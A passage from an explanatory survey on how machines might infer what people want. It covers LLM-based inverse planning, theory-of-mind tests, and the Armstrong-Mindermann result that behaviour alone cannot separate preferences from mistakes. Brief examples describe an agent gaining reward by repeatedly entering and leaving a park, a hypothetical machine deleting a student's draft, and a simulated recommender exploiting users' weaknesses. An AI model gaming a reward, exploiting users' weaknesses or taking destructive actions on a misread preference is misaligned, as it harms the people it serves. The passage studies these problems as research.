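1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, reads a description of the situation and writes the rules of the environment in a formal planning language.
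2. It writes a model of the agent, including the possible goals, beliefs, rewards and costs, and what the agent can see.
3. It turns each frame of a video into symbols, one grid square at a time.
4. An inverse planner calculates which mental states would lead a Boltzmann-rational agent to act as it did in the video.

The researchers compared LIRAS with human judgements on the original food-truck scenarios and on a task in which an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to reach a space station and can pick up care packages on the way. The observer has to infer how hard each terrain is to cross and how much the astronaut values each package. The table shows correlations with people's average answers.

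| | Food trucks: beliefs | Food trucks: desires | Astronaut: rewards | Astronaut: costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| LIRAS without the inverse planner | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

In the second row, Gemini wrote the same models but then answered the questions itself, and nearly all the agreement with people disappeared. The model that Baker and colleagues wrote by hand for the food trucks reached 0.78 for beliefs and 0.91 for desires. LIRAS did about as well on beliefs and worse on desires, although it was also tested on the five scenarios that Baker and colleagues had left out.

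LIRAS recovers rewards, and in the astronaut task it separates them from the effort of travel. A planner could use both on a new map. But the rewards cover only what the language model wrote into the agent model, so they are a narrow description of what someone wants.

Another test shows why it helps to write a new model each time. A player collects keys to open doors and reach one of four gems, and the instructions state how the keys work. In one maze, the player walks up and then right, towards a blue key. When each key opened only one door, people rated gem B the most likely goal, because a player who wanted another gem would have fetched closer keys. When keys were reusable, the same key could also open the way to gem A, and people rated A and B about equally. LIRAS made the same adjustment. OpenAI's o3, a larger model that reasons at length before it answers, did the opposite, rating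 A and B about equally when each key opened only one door and favouring B alone when keys were reusable.

Across all the mazes with reusable keys, o3's judgments had a correlation of 0.52 with people's, compared with 0.75 for LIRAS. On the other versions of the game, o3's correlation was between 0.73 and 0.81, about the same as that of LIRAS.

LIRAS works only on grids, and someone must specify which actions are possible and what they do. People usually work out such constraints for themselves, such as that nobody can walk through a building. As with the original food-truck results, the correlations measure how well the model's inferences match human observers' judgments, not how well they match what the agent wanted.

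### Representing the agent as a short program

A pedestrian who waits for a green light and then crosses is following a routine, and her next move doesn't depend on where she is going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system called ROTE. A language model reads a record of what an agent saw and did, then writes 30 short Python programs that might have produced the behaviour. In one program the agent might patrol the edge of the grid, and in another it might carry toys to chairs.

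ROTE treats each program as a hypothesis about how the agent behaves. The action that the program predicts gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε in case the agent deviates from its routine. If ε is 0.1 and there are six actions, the predicted action gets 0.9 and each of the others gets 0.02. If only one of two programs predicts a step correctly, that step therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by 45. A program's prior is the probability that the language model assigned to its text, which tends to favour short programs. ROTE then runs the programs and weights their predictions by their posterior probabilities.

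Jha and colleagues tested it on people and scripted agents moving around a small grid with coloured blocks, and on AI agents doing chores in a simulated house. The table gives each method's best accuracy with any of three small language models.

| Observed agent | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52.2% | 34.0% | 20.2% |
| People, several steps ahead | 32.9% | 17.6% | 15.6% |
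| AI agents doing chores, next action | 53.7% | 33.3% | 5.0% |

For the people, the other two methods did about as well as random guessing among six actions. But AutoToM's scores are probably too low to measure inverse planning fairly. It got nothing right with two of the three language models, which suggests that these models couldn't run the method properly. Its developers used GPT-4o, a much stronger model.

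ROTE did not differ significantly from 25 human observers in how accurately it predicted people's next actions, even though the observers had seen three extra recordings of each agent. ROTE was better at anticipating repetitive movements, and people were better when the agent had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The language model's programs also generalised to new grids better than the other methods' predictions did, without being rewritten.

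ROTE only predicts actions, as Jha and colleagues point out. A program that carries toys to chairs does not specify how much the agent wants the toys there, or whether the agent would use a box if all the chairs were full, so a machine built to help the agent would have to guess both.

Reward functions can also be written as code. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a language model write candidate programs, and used an evolutionary search to repeatedly change them and keep those that best explained expert demonstrations. Agents trained on these rewards performed well in simulated robotics, grid tasks and phone apps. People can read the code, so they might notice that a reward gives 20 points for entering a park and takes away only 18 for leaving, which lets an agent gain points by going in and out repeatedly. But if two plausible rewards fit the same demonstrations, reading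 the code won't show which one is right.

### How newer models do alone

Most of the unaided models in these comparisons date from 2024, and their low scores don't describe current systems. Scores have risen a lot on stories about false beliefs. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a version of the Sally-Anne test. Adults who know the object's real location tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave a probability of about 100% that the character would look in the container that matched the character's belief, in every condition. GPT-4o had given 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

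GPT-5 does worse on some other story tests. In *OmniToM* (2026), it scored 88.9 on false-belief stories and 73.3 on stories about social blunders, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96.3 and 79.4.

Good results on false-belief stories don't establish that a model can infer preferences. The answer in such a story follows from stated facts about who saw what, but people's choices rarely show what they want so clearly.

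#### Choices

Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested preference inference directly. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's utility for a flight is

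$$U(o,\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} o_k\,\theta_k,$$

where $o_k$ is the value of feature $k$ and $\theta_k$ is the weight that the user gives it, between −1 and 1. This is a reward function of the kind Abbeel and Ng assumed, a weighted sum of features, so the task is a small IRL problem in which each episode lasts one step. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without special training often just assume that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

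Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared the recommendations of three versions of Gemma 2, a small model with nine billion parameters, with those of an ideal Bayesian assistant. The original model agreed with the assistant about a third of the time, as random guessing would. Training on the users' actual choices raised agreement to 69%, and training instead on the assistant's own recommendations, including its mistakes, raised it to 84%. The assistant's recommendations probably worked better because they show how much the evidence supports at each stage, whereas a user's first choice depends on preference weights that nobody could know yet.

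The researchers could also read estimates of the user's weights from the middle layers of the version trained on the assistant's recommendations. Changing these estimates changed the recommendations to some extent. Transferring them to the version trained on users' choices improved its recommendations, but not to the level of the first version. So training can give a language model something like a probability distribution over reward functions, which it partly uses. The simulated users always chose the flight with the highest utility, though, and the models' accuracy dropped when the researchers replaced three of the five choices with random ones.

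#### Edits and dialogue

People also reveal preferences when they correct a machine's work. *DoubleAgents* (2025) has a language model summarise the changes that users make to its plans and emails. In one example, a user removes Tracy and Jack from a list of people to contact but keeps Tanya and Adam, who are faculty members. The user may want to contact faculty first, or may have spoken to Tracy and Jack already.

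Kikuta's *Edit Recommendation* (2026) used logs of real conversations to test whether a language model can predict the changes a user will ask for, and found that some requests are inherently hard to predict. Kikuta added a second model that withholds suggestions when they are unlikely to be right. Among the cases in which the user saw suggestions, this raised the share with at least one correct suggestion out of five by 12 to 25 percentage points. An assistant can therefore be more reliable if it detects when it can't predict what the user wants, though it still predicts only the next request.

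Dialogue has an advantage over silent observation because the observer can ask questions. In an early example, *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) used what people said while booking flights to infer weights like those in the flight task, so that a system could choose later flights without further instructions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) lets people check the inference. After each choice between two options, it shows them in plain language what the system would conclude, and they can confirm or edit it. Someone who picked a direct flight for its departure time could delete the conclusion that she dislikes stopovers, which her choice alone would not have ruled out.

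Researchers often test such systems on simulated users. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses 60, each with written preferences about style that an assistant can learn over 60 sessions. Having the preferences in writing makes it easy to check the assistant's behaviour against them. Real users may have vaguer preferences, or change their minds between sessions.

#### Acting on an inference

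In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play games that reward anticipating an opponent. In one, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, and the employer, an algorithm that took the player's expectations into account, chose whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it did better than people and adapted to opponents that reasoned at different depths.

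Other models earned more when the researchers told them to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff in the employee game rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were right less often than a coin toss. A higher payoff therefore doesn't prove that a model understands its opponent better. The games also gave the models a reason to use their inferences against the other player, whereas an assistant would have to use them on the person's behalf.

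### What the tests measure

The dispute over these scores began with false-belief stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new stories, so that models could not have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to such stories. In a well-known one, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, an older model, passed the original but often failed the altered versions, as if it were repeating the usual answer to that type of story.

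Comparisons with children's ages are also unreliable. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 at the level of a nine-year-old and the more capable GPT-4 at the level of a six- or seven-year-old, which suggests that the age depends heavily on the test. The survey cites a call for benchmarks that can't have been in the models' training data.

GPT-5's near-perfect score answers part of Ullman's objection. The test varied the names, colours and objects, so the model can't have relied on memorised wording. But the plot stayed the same, and familiarity with it might have been enough. Failures are also ambiguous, because a model may miss the word "transparent" and still be able to infer that people believe what they see.

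Other tests try to determine how a model reaches its answers. In the games, Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical models of human reasoning to each player's moves, to see whether the player was responding to the opponent or just repeating moves that had worked before. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* applies the same approach to teaching. A language model sees a learner's route through a network of paths and reveals one connection to help the learner find a better route. Its choices can indicate whether it worked out which connections the learner didn't know about or followed a simpler rule, such as pointing to the largest reward. The study of the flight models looked for the inferred preferences inside the neural network. Its results are good evidence that those particular models inferred preferences in a form they could use, and Qiu and colleagues concluded that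 the skill carries over to new domains.

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues for combining language models with probabilistic programs and Bayesian models of thought. The results of LAIP, AutoToM and LIRAS support this for the language models they used, but newer models may need less help. A hybrid would still let people read its hypotheses and see how much weight each one gets.

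The dispute matters for preferences because a model that relies on familiar patterns will tend to assume that each person wants what people in that situation usually want. If it assumes that travellers want the cheapest flight, it may be right about most of them. But it will be wrong about a traveller who would pay more to avoid a stopover, a preference it should have learned from her choices.

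## Separating what a person wants from the mistakes they make

A traveller who always books the cheapest flight may care most about money, or she may care more about arriving rested but forget each time how much stopovers tire her. Her bookings are the same in both cases, so the observer has to rely on its behavioural model to decide between them. In most of the methods so far, researchers wrote that model in advance. An observer that could learn the model from her behaviour would simultaneously find out what she wants and where she goes wrong.

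### The easy goal inference problem

In his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set aside every practical obstacle to separating what a person wants from the mistakes they make. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this problem easy because real observers have much less to work with, yet he considered it wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

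*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that shows why the table isn't enough. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We could tell from the table that she will do the same next year, but not whether she wanted to finish on time and misjudged the work, or whether she likes long nights of writing. A machine that concluded she likes the long nights might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

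If a machine only has to do a task as well as the person does, it can copy her without separating what she wants from her mistakes. Christiano was concerned with machines that are supposed to do better. A more accurate model of the student doesn't make this possible, although in most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one. It only predicts her lateness more exactly, and a machine that acted on a perfect model would miss the deadline just as she does. To improve on her, the machine has to drop some of what she does and keep the rest. The *error model* is the part of the behavioural model that distinguishes the two, and Christiano called it "the main affair".

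Ordinary training can't supply an error model, because "the student misjudged the work" and "the student likes long nights" predict the same actions and so get the same score. Christiano also doubted that brain science would separate what she wants from her mistakes. Evolution shaped the brain for reproduction, so on a principled account the brain would probably be optimising reproductive success, which isn't what the student wants from her paper. He thought science was more likely to show that the question is badly defined.

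He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. He did not expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Why any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann formalised this difficulty. They assumed an observer that knows the environment and the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, and asked which pairs of a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ would produce that policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. They proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

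To prove this, let $p$ be a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. The woman in the corridor may have walked to the pear because she wanted it, or she may have wanted the apple but had a planner that sends her to square 5 whatever she wants. That planner is absurd, but her behaviour cannot rule it out.

This problem is worse than the one an observer has when it knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, in one standard model, an observer who knows the planner can determine the reward up to a potential that depends on the state. Watching the agent in more environments then helps to narrow down the reward. It doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because the absurd planner can output the right policy for each environment.

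In Bayesian terms, the observer needs the probability of the behaviour given a reward function, which is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

A learner needs $P(p)$, a prior over planners, before it can treat any behaviour as evidence about rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this requirement to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

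They single out three pairs that reproduce any policy at all. The table applies them to the woman with the pear.

| Planner | Reward function | What she wants, on this account | What a machine would do for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what she does | Keep her doing it |
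| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | To do anything else | Stop her |

On the first two accounts, she never makes a mistake. On the last, every step she takes is one.

The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both signs reversed, and the same trick works on any pair. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with a reward function what $p$ would do with its opposite. Then

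$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

because the two minus signs cancel. Whatever reward function the observer settles on, the exact opposite explains the behaviour equally well. The person on that account wants the reverse of what she seems to want and is exactly as bad at getting it as she seemed to be good.

### The sweets with an unreliable planner

This affects a Bayesian observer watching the boy who could fetch a red sweet 2 steps away or a blue one 4 steps away. With β at 0.5, each blue choice made hypothesis B, that he prefers blue, more probable than hypothesis A, that he likes both equally.

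Now suppose that, before seeing the boy choose, the observer considers β = 0.5 and β = −0.5 equally likely. If β is negative, the worse an option is for the boy, the more likely he is to choose it. The chance that he chooses blue is as follows.

| Hypothesis | β = 0.5 | β = −0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: red 6, blue 6 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| B: red 6, blue 10 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.5 |

If A and B start out equally likely, the probability of B stays at exactly 0.5 after one blue choice, and even after a hundred. After ten blue choices, the observer has learned that the boy almost certainly either prefers blue and plans well, or likes both sweets equally and keeps taking a needlessly long walk, but it can't tell which.

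Moving the sweets breaks this tie. If both sweets are 4 steps away, a boy who likes them equally chooses blue half the time whatever his β is, because neither choice is worse. A boy who prefers blue and plans well chooses it with probability 0.881. Five blue choices in the new arrangement, added to the earlier ten, raise the probability of B to about 94%.

But no arrangement of the room can distinguish B from its opposite. Suppose red is worth −6 to the boy, blue is worth −10, each step is worth +1 and β is −0.5. This boy dislikes sweets, dislikes blue ones most, enjoys walking and tends to do what he likes least. In the original room, fetching red is worth −4 to him and fetching blue −6, compared with 4 and 6 under B. The negative β cancels the change of sign, so he still chooses blue with probability 0.731. He chooses it with probability 0.881 when the distances are equal, and his choice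 probabilities match those under B in every other possible room.

A machine that accepted B would bring the boy the blue sweet, while one that accepted the opposite would hide the sweets and send him on long walks. The observer avoided the second conclusion only because its list of hypotheses left it out, and that omission was already an assumption about what boys are like.

### How badly a cautious machine can do

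A machine might accept that it doesn't know the reward function and try to act so that no possible reward function makes its behaviour very bad. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, which limits how well this can work. For any policy π that the machine follows,

$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi',\,R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R),$$

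where Reg is the regret of a policy under a reward function. In words, there is always some reward function under which the machine's regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have.

The half comes from comparing a reward function with its negative. Suppose that under some reward function the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns 0. A machine whose policy earns 7 has a regret of 3. If the true reward function is instead the negative of that one, the machine earns −7. The policy that earned 0 still earns 0, so the machine's regret is at least 7. The two regrets always add up to at least 10. A machine whose policy earns 5 has a regret of at least 5 under either reward function.

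The theorem covers the worst case but doesn't show how likely it is. Most people would reject the idea that a boy hates the sweets he keeps running for, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a machine could reject it too by preferring simple explanations.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Occam's razor is the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. A common way to make it precise is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. In the usual prior, each extra bit of program halves the probability, so an explanation that needs 20 more bits than another starts out about a million times less likely. An observer might hope that "she plans fairly well and wants the pear" needs a short program, and that a planner made to reproduce her particular behaviour needs a long one.

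That hope overlooks how much a pair has to explain. The policy covers everything she would do in every situation, slips and habits included, and any compatible pair has to reproduce all of it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. And anyone who has a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to write a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward and output the policy" together with "the reward is zero". If $K$ stands for complexity, $p_\pi$ for the indifferent planner, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the lengths of these short additions, then

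$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

for every compatible pair $(p, R)$. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest. Reversing two signs also takes only a short program, so a pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

The simplicity results are less solid than the earlier ones. The one-line theorem, the three degenerate pairs and the equivalence of opposites are fully proved and involve no measure of simplicity. The simplicity results are proved only for programming languages in which a few operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, add at most $c$ bits. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language *c-reasonable*. Someone could design a perverse language in which the single character 0 stands for the woman's true planner and reward function and every other pair takes an enormous program. No agreed definition excludes such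 languages, so the claim that $c$ is small for the languages people use is a judgement. It's plausible, because a programmer could write each operation in a few lines.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the pair people would consider correct is far more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, an effect called anchoring. The correct pair would have to include how strongly anchoring affects a person, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to contain many judgements about what counts as a mistake, which aren't in the behaviour.

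Occam's razor would fail even if this conjecture were false. If the correct pair were as simple as the degenerate ones, it would tie with them and with its own opposite.

Other measures of simplicity have the same weakness. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the degenerate pairs close to the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but someone could build a new degenerate pair that meets this requirement by acting like the indifferent pair in half of all situations and like the greedy pair in the rest.

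### Building known mistakes into the model

The observer needs *normative assumptions*. Armstrong defines them in *Normative assumptions* as assumptions, "not derived from observations about the world", that distinguish between accounts of what someone wants and how rational they are. The most direct way to supply one is to build a well-documented human mistake into the planner.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) tries to separate what people want from the mistakes they make when tempted. It considers people such as someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still fail to identify what this person values.

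They used *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward that is $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. Ordinary discounting shrinks a reward by the same proportion at every step, so an agent's ranking of two rewards doesn't change just because both come closer. Hyperbolic discounting shrinks a reward by a larger proportion over the first steps of delay than over later ones, so the ranking can reverse. A person may prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, yet take the \$100 when day 30 arrives.

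Suppose a woman values a meal at a vegetarian café at 12 and a doughnut at 6, with $k = 1$. The café is 5 steps away, and the direct route passes a doughnut shop after 3 steps. When she sets out, the café counts for 12/6 = 2 and the doughnut for 6/4 = 1.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut counts for 6 and the café, still 2 steps away, for only 12/3 = 4, so she goes in.

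Evans and colleagues call an agent *naive* if it doesn't foresee this change of mind, and *sophisticated* if it does and plans around it. If a quieter 6-step route avoids the shop, the café is worth 12/7 = 1.71 to the sophisticated agent by that route. This is more than the 1.5 she would get by giving in, so she takes the detour. An observer who knows nothing about temptation would see no reason for the naive agent to walk halfway to the café or for the sophisticated agent to take the detour.

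Their observer infers the agent's preferences together with its beliefs, its discount rate, its level of random error, and whether it is naive or sophisticated. In one test, the agent ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour. The observer assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as a random error.

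The researchers compared these inferences with human judgements. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that most people think so. Another 120 people rated explanations for the naive and the sophisticated route. They rated temptation highest, but they had already seen the agent choose the café twice. When 71 people who hadn't seen those earlier choices wrote their own explanations, they gave false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model's three most plausible explanations were the same as theirs. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that the field needs a standard other than human judgement.

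The model can identify only the mistakes its designers thought of, and it gives no grounds for calling them mistakes. The woman prefers the café when she sets out and the doughnut when she reaches the shop. Hyperbolic discounting describes both preferences but doesn't determine which one a machine should serve. Evans and colleagues chose the undiscounted values, which favour the café. When Shah used cake as an example of short-term bias in an interview with Daniel Filan, Filan objected that a person can care about a long life and still eat some cake.

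### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid listing biases at all. They had a neural network learn the planner from demonstrations while also inferring the rewards. Because of the theorem, they knew this couldn't work without some further assumption, so they tried two:

- The observer knows the demonstrator's reward function in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
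- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

Both versions also assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

They tested the methods on simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 mazes with rewards on seven squares. One demonstrator planned perfectly. Of the other five, one was naive about temptation, one was sophisticated about it, one looked only a short way ahead, one was too confident that its moves would succeed, and one was not confident enough. Each of the six also had a version that made random errors. The researchers then had a perfect planner act on the inferred rewards and measured how much of the highest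 possible true reward it earned. The table gives the average for each group of six.

| Method | No random errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Neural planner, learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Neural planner, assumes perfect planning | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% |
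| Exact planner, assumes near-perfect planning | 95.8% | 48.1% |

Learning the planner was the safer choice when the observer didn't know what kind of demonstrator it had. Over all twelve demonstrators, the learned planners averaged 89.5% and 86.4%, compared with 79.7% for the better of the two fixed assumptions. But the learned planners were neural networks, which plan only approximately. With the perfect demonstrator, they reached about 87% and 86%, while the exact planner reached 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss "dwarfs" the benefit of learning the biases, which is a little strong for a loss of 11 or 12 points against a gain of 7 to 10. The exact planner also did very badly with some of the demonstrators that made random errors. Still, when demonstrators made only systematic mistakes, ignoring the mistakes and planning exactly worked better than learning them and planning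 approximately.

One version learned the planner and the rewards together, with no known rewards and no near-optimal start. It predicted what demonstrators would do in new mazes better than any other method. For the perfect demonstrator it was right 72.4% of the time, while the exact planner was right only 25.7% of the time, partly because several moves are often equally good. But acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the possible total, compared with 98.1% for the exact planner's. The score was 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards had nothing to do with any of them and that the learned planner accounted for all of the behaviour, much like the indifferent planner in the theorem. This is the clearest experimental support for Christiano's claim that better prediction doesn't lead to better knowledge of what someone wants.

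The two assumptions that worked are normative. One starts from a near-optimal planner, which rules out in advance that the demonstrator is trying to fail. The other requires known rewards, which have to come from somewhere other than behaviour. Filan suggested borrowing a method from economics and paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning as one. That works for an experiment, but it can't be used for everything people care about.

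Shah later told Filan that he was "not at all convinced" that the method would matter for aligning very capable AI. He still expected a helpful assistant to infer preferences, but he imagined it relying mostly on other sources, such as reading, surveys and asking people whether its plans seem good.

It may also be undesirable for a machine to have a detailed model of people's errors. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends videos. Each user had five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, and was more likely to finish a video that matched both. Users finished about 77% of the videos chosen by a system that knew everything about them and tried to get them to finish. They finished about 46% when the system always picked the video they would like best. Compared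 with doing something else, watching left the first system's users about 2.4 points worse off per video and the second system's users about 3 points better off.

Gorman and Armstrong also found that a system that started out knowing only users' weaknesses did them more harm than one that started out knowing only their preferences. This follows largely from the set-up, in which satisfying a preference benefits the user and exploiting a weakness doesn't. But the simulation shows that a model of people's errors is as useful for exploiting them as for helping them. Gorman and Armstrong concluded that a machine should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and then working out values from behaviour.

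### Borrowing the way people judge each other

People seem to separate wants from mistakes every day, although the theorem rules this out. Almost anyone who sees a drunk man fail three times to unlock his front door would conclude that he wants to go inside and is too drunk to manage the key, rather than that he enjoys scratching the lock. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

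If people already have the missing assumptions, a machine could acquire them by learning to judge people as people do, without anyone having to write them down. Many of the systems in earlier sections already aim at this, since researchers judged them by how well they agreed with human observers. That agreement is poor evidence of what someone really wants, but it is the right measure of whether a system separates wants from mistakes as people do.

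Armstrong himself developed a version of this argument in *Humans interpreting humans*. He gives examples of judgements that nearly everyone accepts, including the people being judged. For example, somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, and somebody who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans. He explains this agreement by arguing that people all have similar mental machinery for assessing others, and use much the same machinery to assess themselves. He turns this into an explicit normative assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about the other's actual preferences and rationality.

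The assumption needed to separate a person's preferences from their mistakes may be much simpler than the preferences themselves. In *"Normative assumptions" need not be complex*, Armstrong argues that a fairly short procedure could extract a very complicated reward function from a person, because it only has to work on humans and can take for granted how humans are built. For example, the rule "use the person's own model of what they want" is short even though it refers to a complicated model.

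One way to apply such a rule is to examine the person's reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were even stronger. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have worked out from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite reward functions lead to the same action. An observer who could read her reasoning could see whether she calls because she expects to win or because she expects to lose.

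The observer would have to know what each part of the person's reasoning refers to, which is hard with a computer program and harder with a brain. The approach also gives up the idea that only behaviour matters, since two people who act identically in every situation could have different preferences. Armstrong accepts this consequence in *Three anchorings number attitude and taste*.

The other way is to learn from what people say about each other. Gorman and Armstrong compare this to *semi-supervised* learning, in which a system learns from a large amount of raw data and a few examples that people have labelled. Here the raw data is behaviour, and the labels are judgements such as "he is angry, and that's not a good thing". They note that programmers may already add such labels without realising it when they correct "obvious" errors in a dataset.

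Large language models are trained on text that contains an enormous number of these judgements. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested how closely the models match human attribution. In each of 47 cases, a person chose one of several sets of objects, and the observer had to infer what the person liked. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. Current models probably match human inferences about simple choices at least this closely.

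#### Why a machine would still have to use the judgements

The theorem still applies even to a machine that has perfectly learned how people attribute wants to each other, because what people say about the drunk man is also behaviour. The machine can predict both that he will drop the key and that everyone will say he wants to go inside, without treating either as evidence of what he wants. Someone has to decide that it should treat the statements as evidence, and that decision is the normative assumption Armstrong describes.

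In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) answers a reader who granted that simplicity can't separate a pair from its opposite, but thought it might still separate a real, physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong replied that a preference is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the physical person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described how we treat something as a rational agent to predict it. Armstrong's purpose is instead to find out which preferences to satisfy, and the interpretation that predicts best need not be the one that serves this purpose.

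He suggests that people confuse the two because they use empathy for both, so imagining what someone wants also helps them predict what that person will do. A machine without this empathy would have no such reason to prefer the human interpretation. In his view, an AI could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that people are fully rational, and it "would not be wrong."

Some readers will find it hard to accept that there is no fact about whether a drunk man wants to get through his own door. But even if there is one, behaviour alone doesn't reveal it, so developers still have to decide what else the machine should count as evidence. A human-like theory of mind goes a long way towards filling this gap because it supplies judgements that would take too long to write by hand, but it doesn't make a machine defer to those judgements.

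#### Mistakes that everyone makes

A machine that learns to judge people as people do will also learn the errors in those judgements. Liu, Geng and colleagues found that people and language models both overestimate how rationally people choose. They had GPT-4o predict which of two gambles people would choose, in thousands of problems for which they had the real choices. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choice that pays most on average, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

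Earlier experiments found that people also interpret others as more rational than they are. A language model that agrees with human observers at 0.97 therefore probably makes the same error. As a result, some mistakes will look like preferences to both the model and the people checking it.

People can sometimes correct an error that all of them make. Psychologists described many biases only recently, which suggests that nobody had noticed them intuitively. But once people know that digits from a social security number influence what they pay, nearly all of them consider this a mistake. Armstrong notes in *Normative assumptions regret* that almost nobody defends this effect, called anchoring, as a human value. People already believed that irrelevant numbers shouldn't affect what something is worth to them; they just hadn't known they were breaking this rule. A machine that had learned both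 the rule and people's everyday judgements might detect such conflicts before people do.

#### Cases where people disagree

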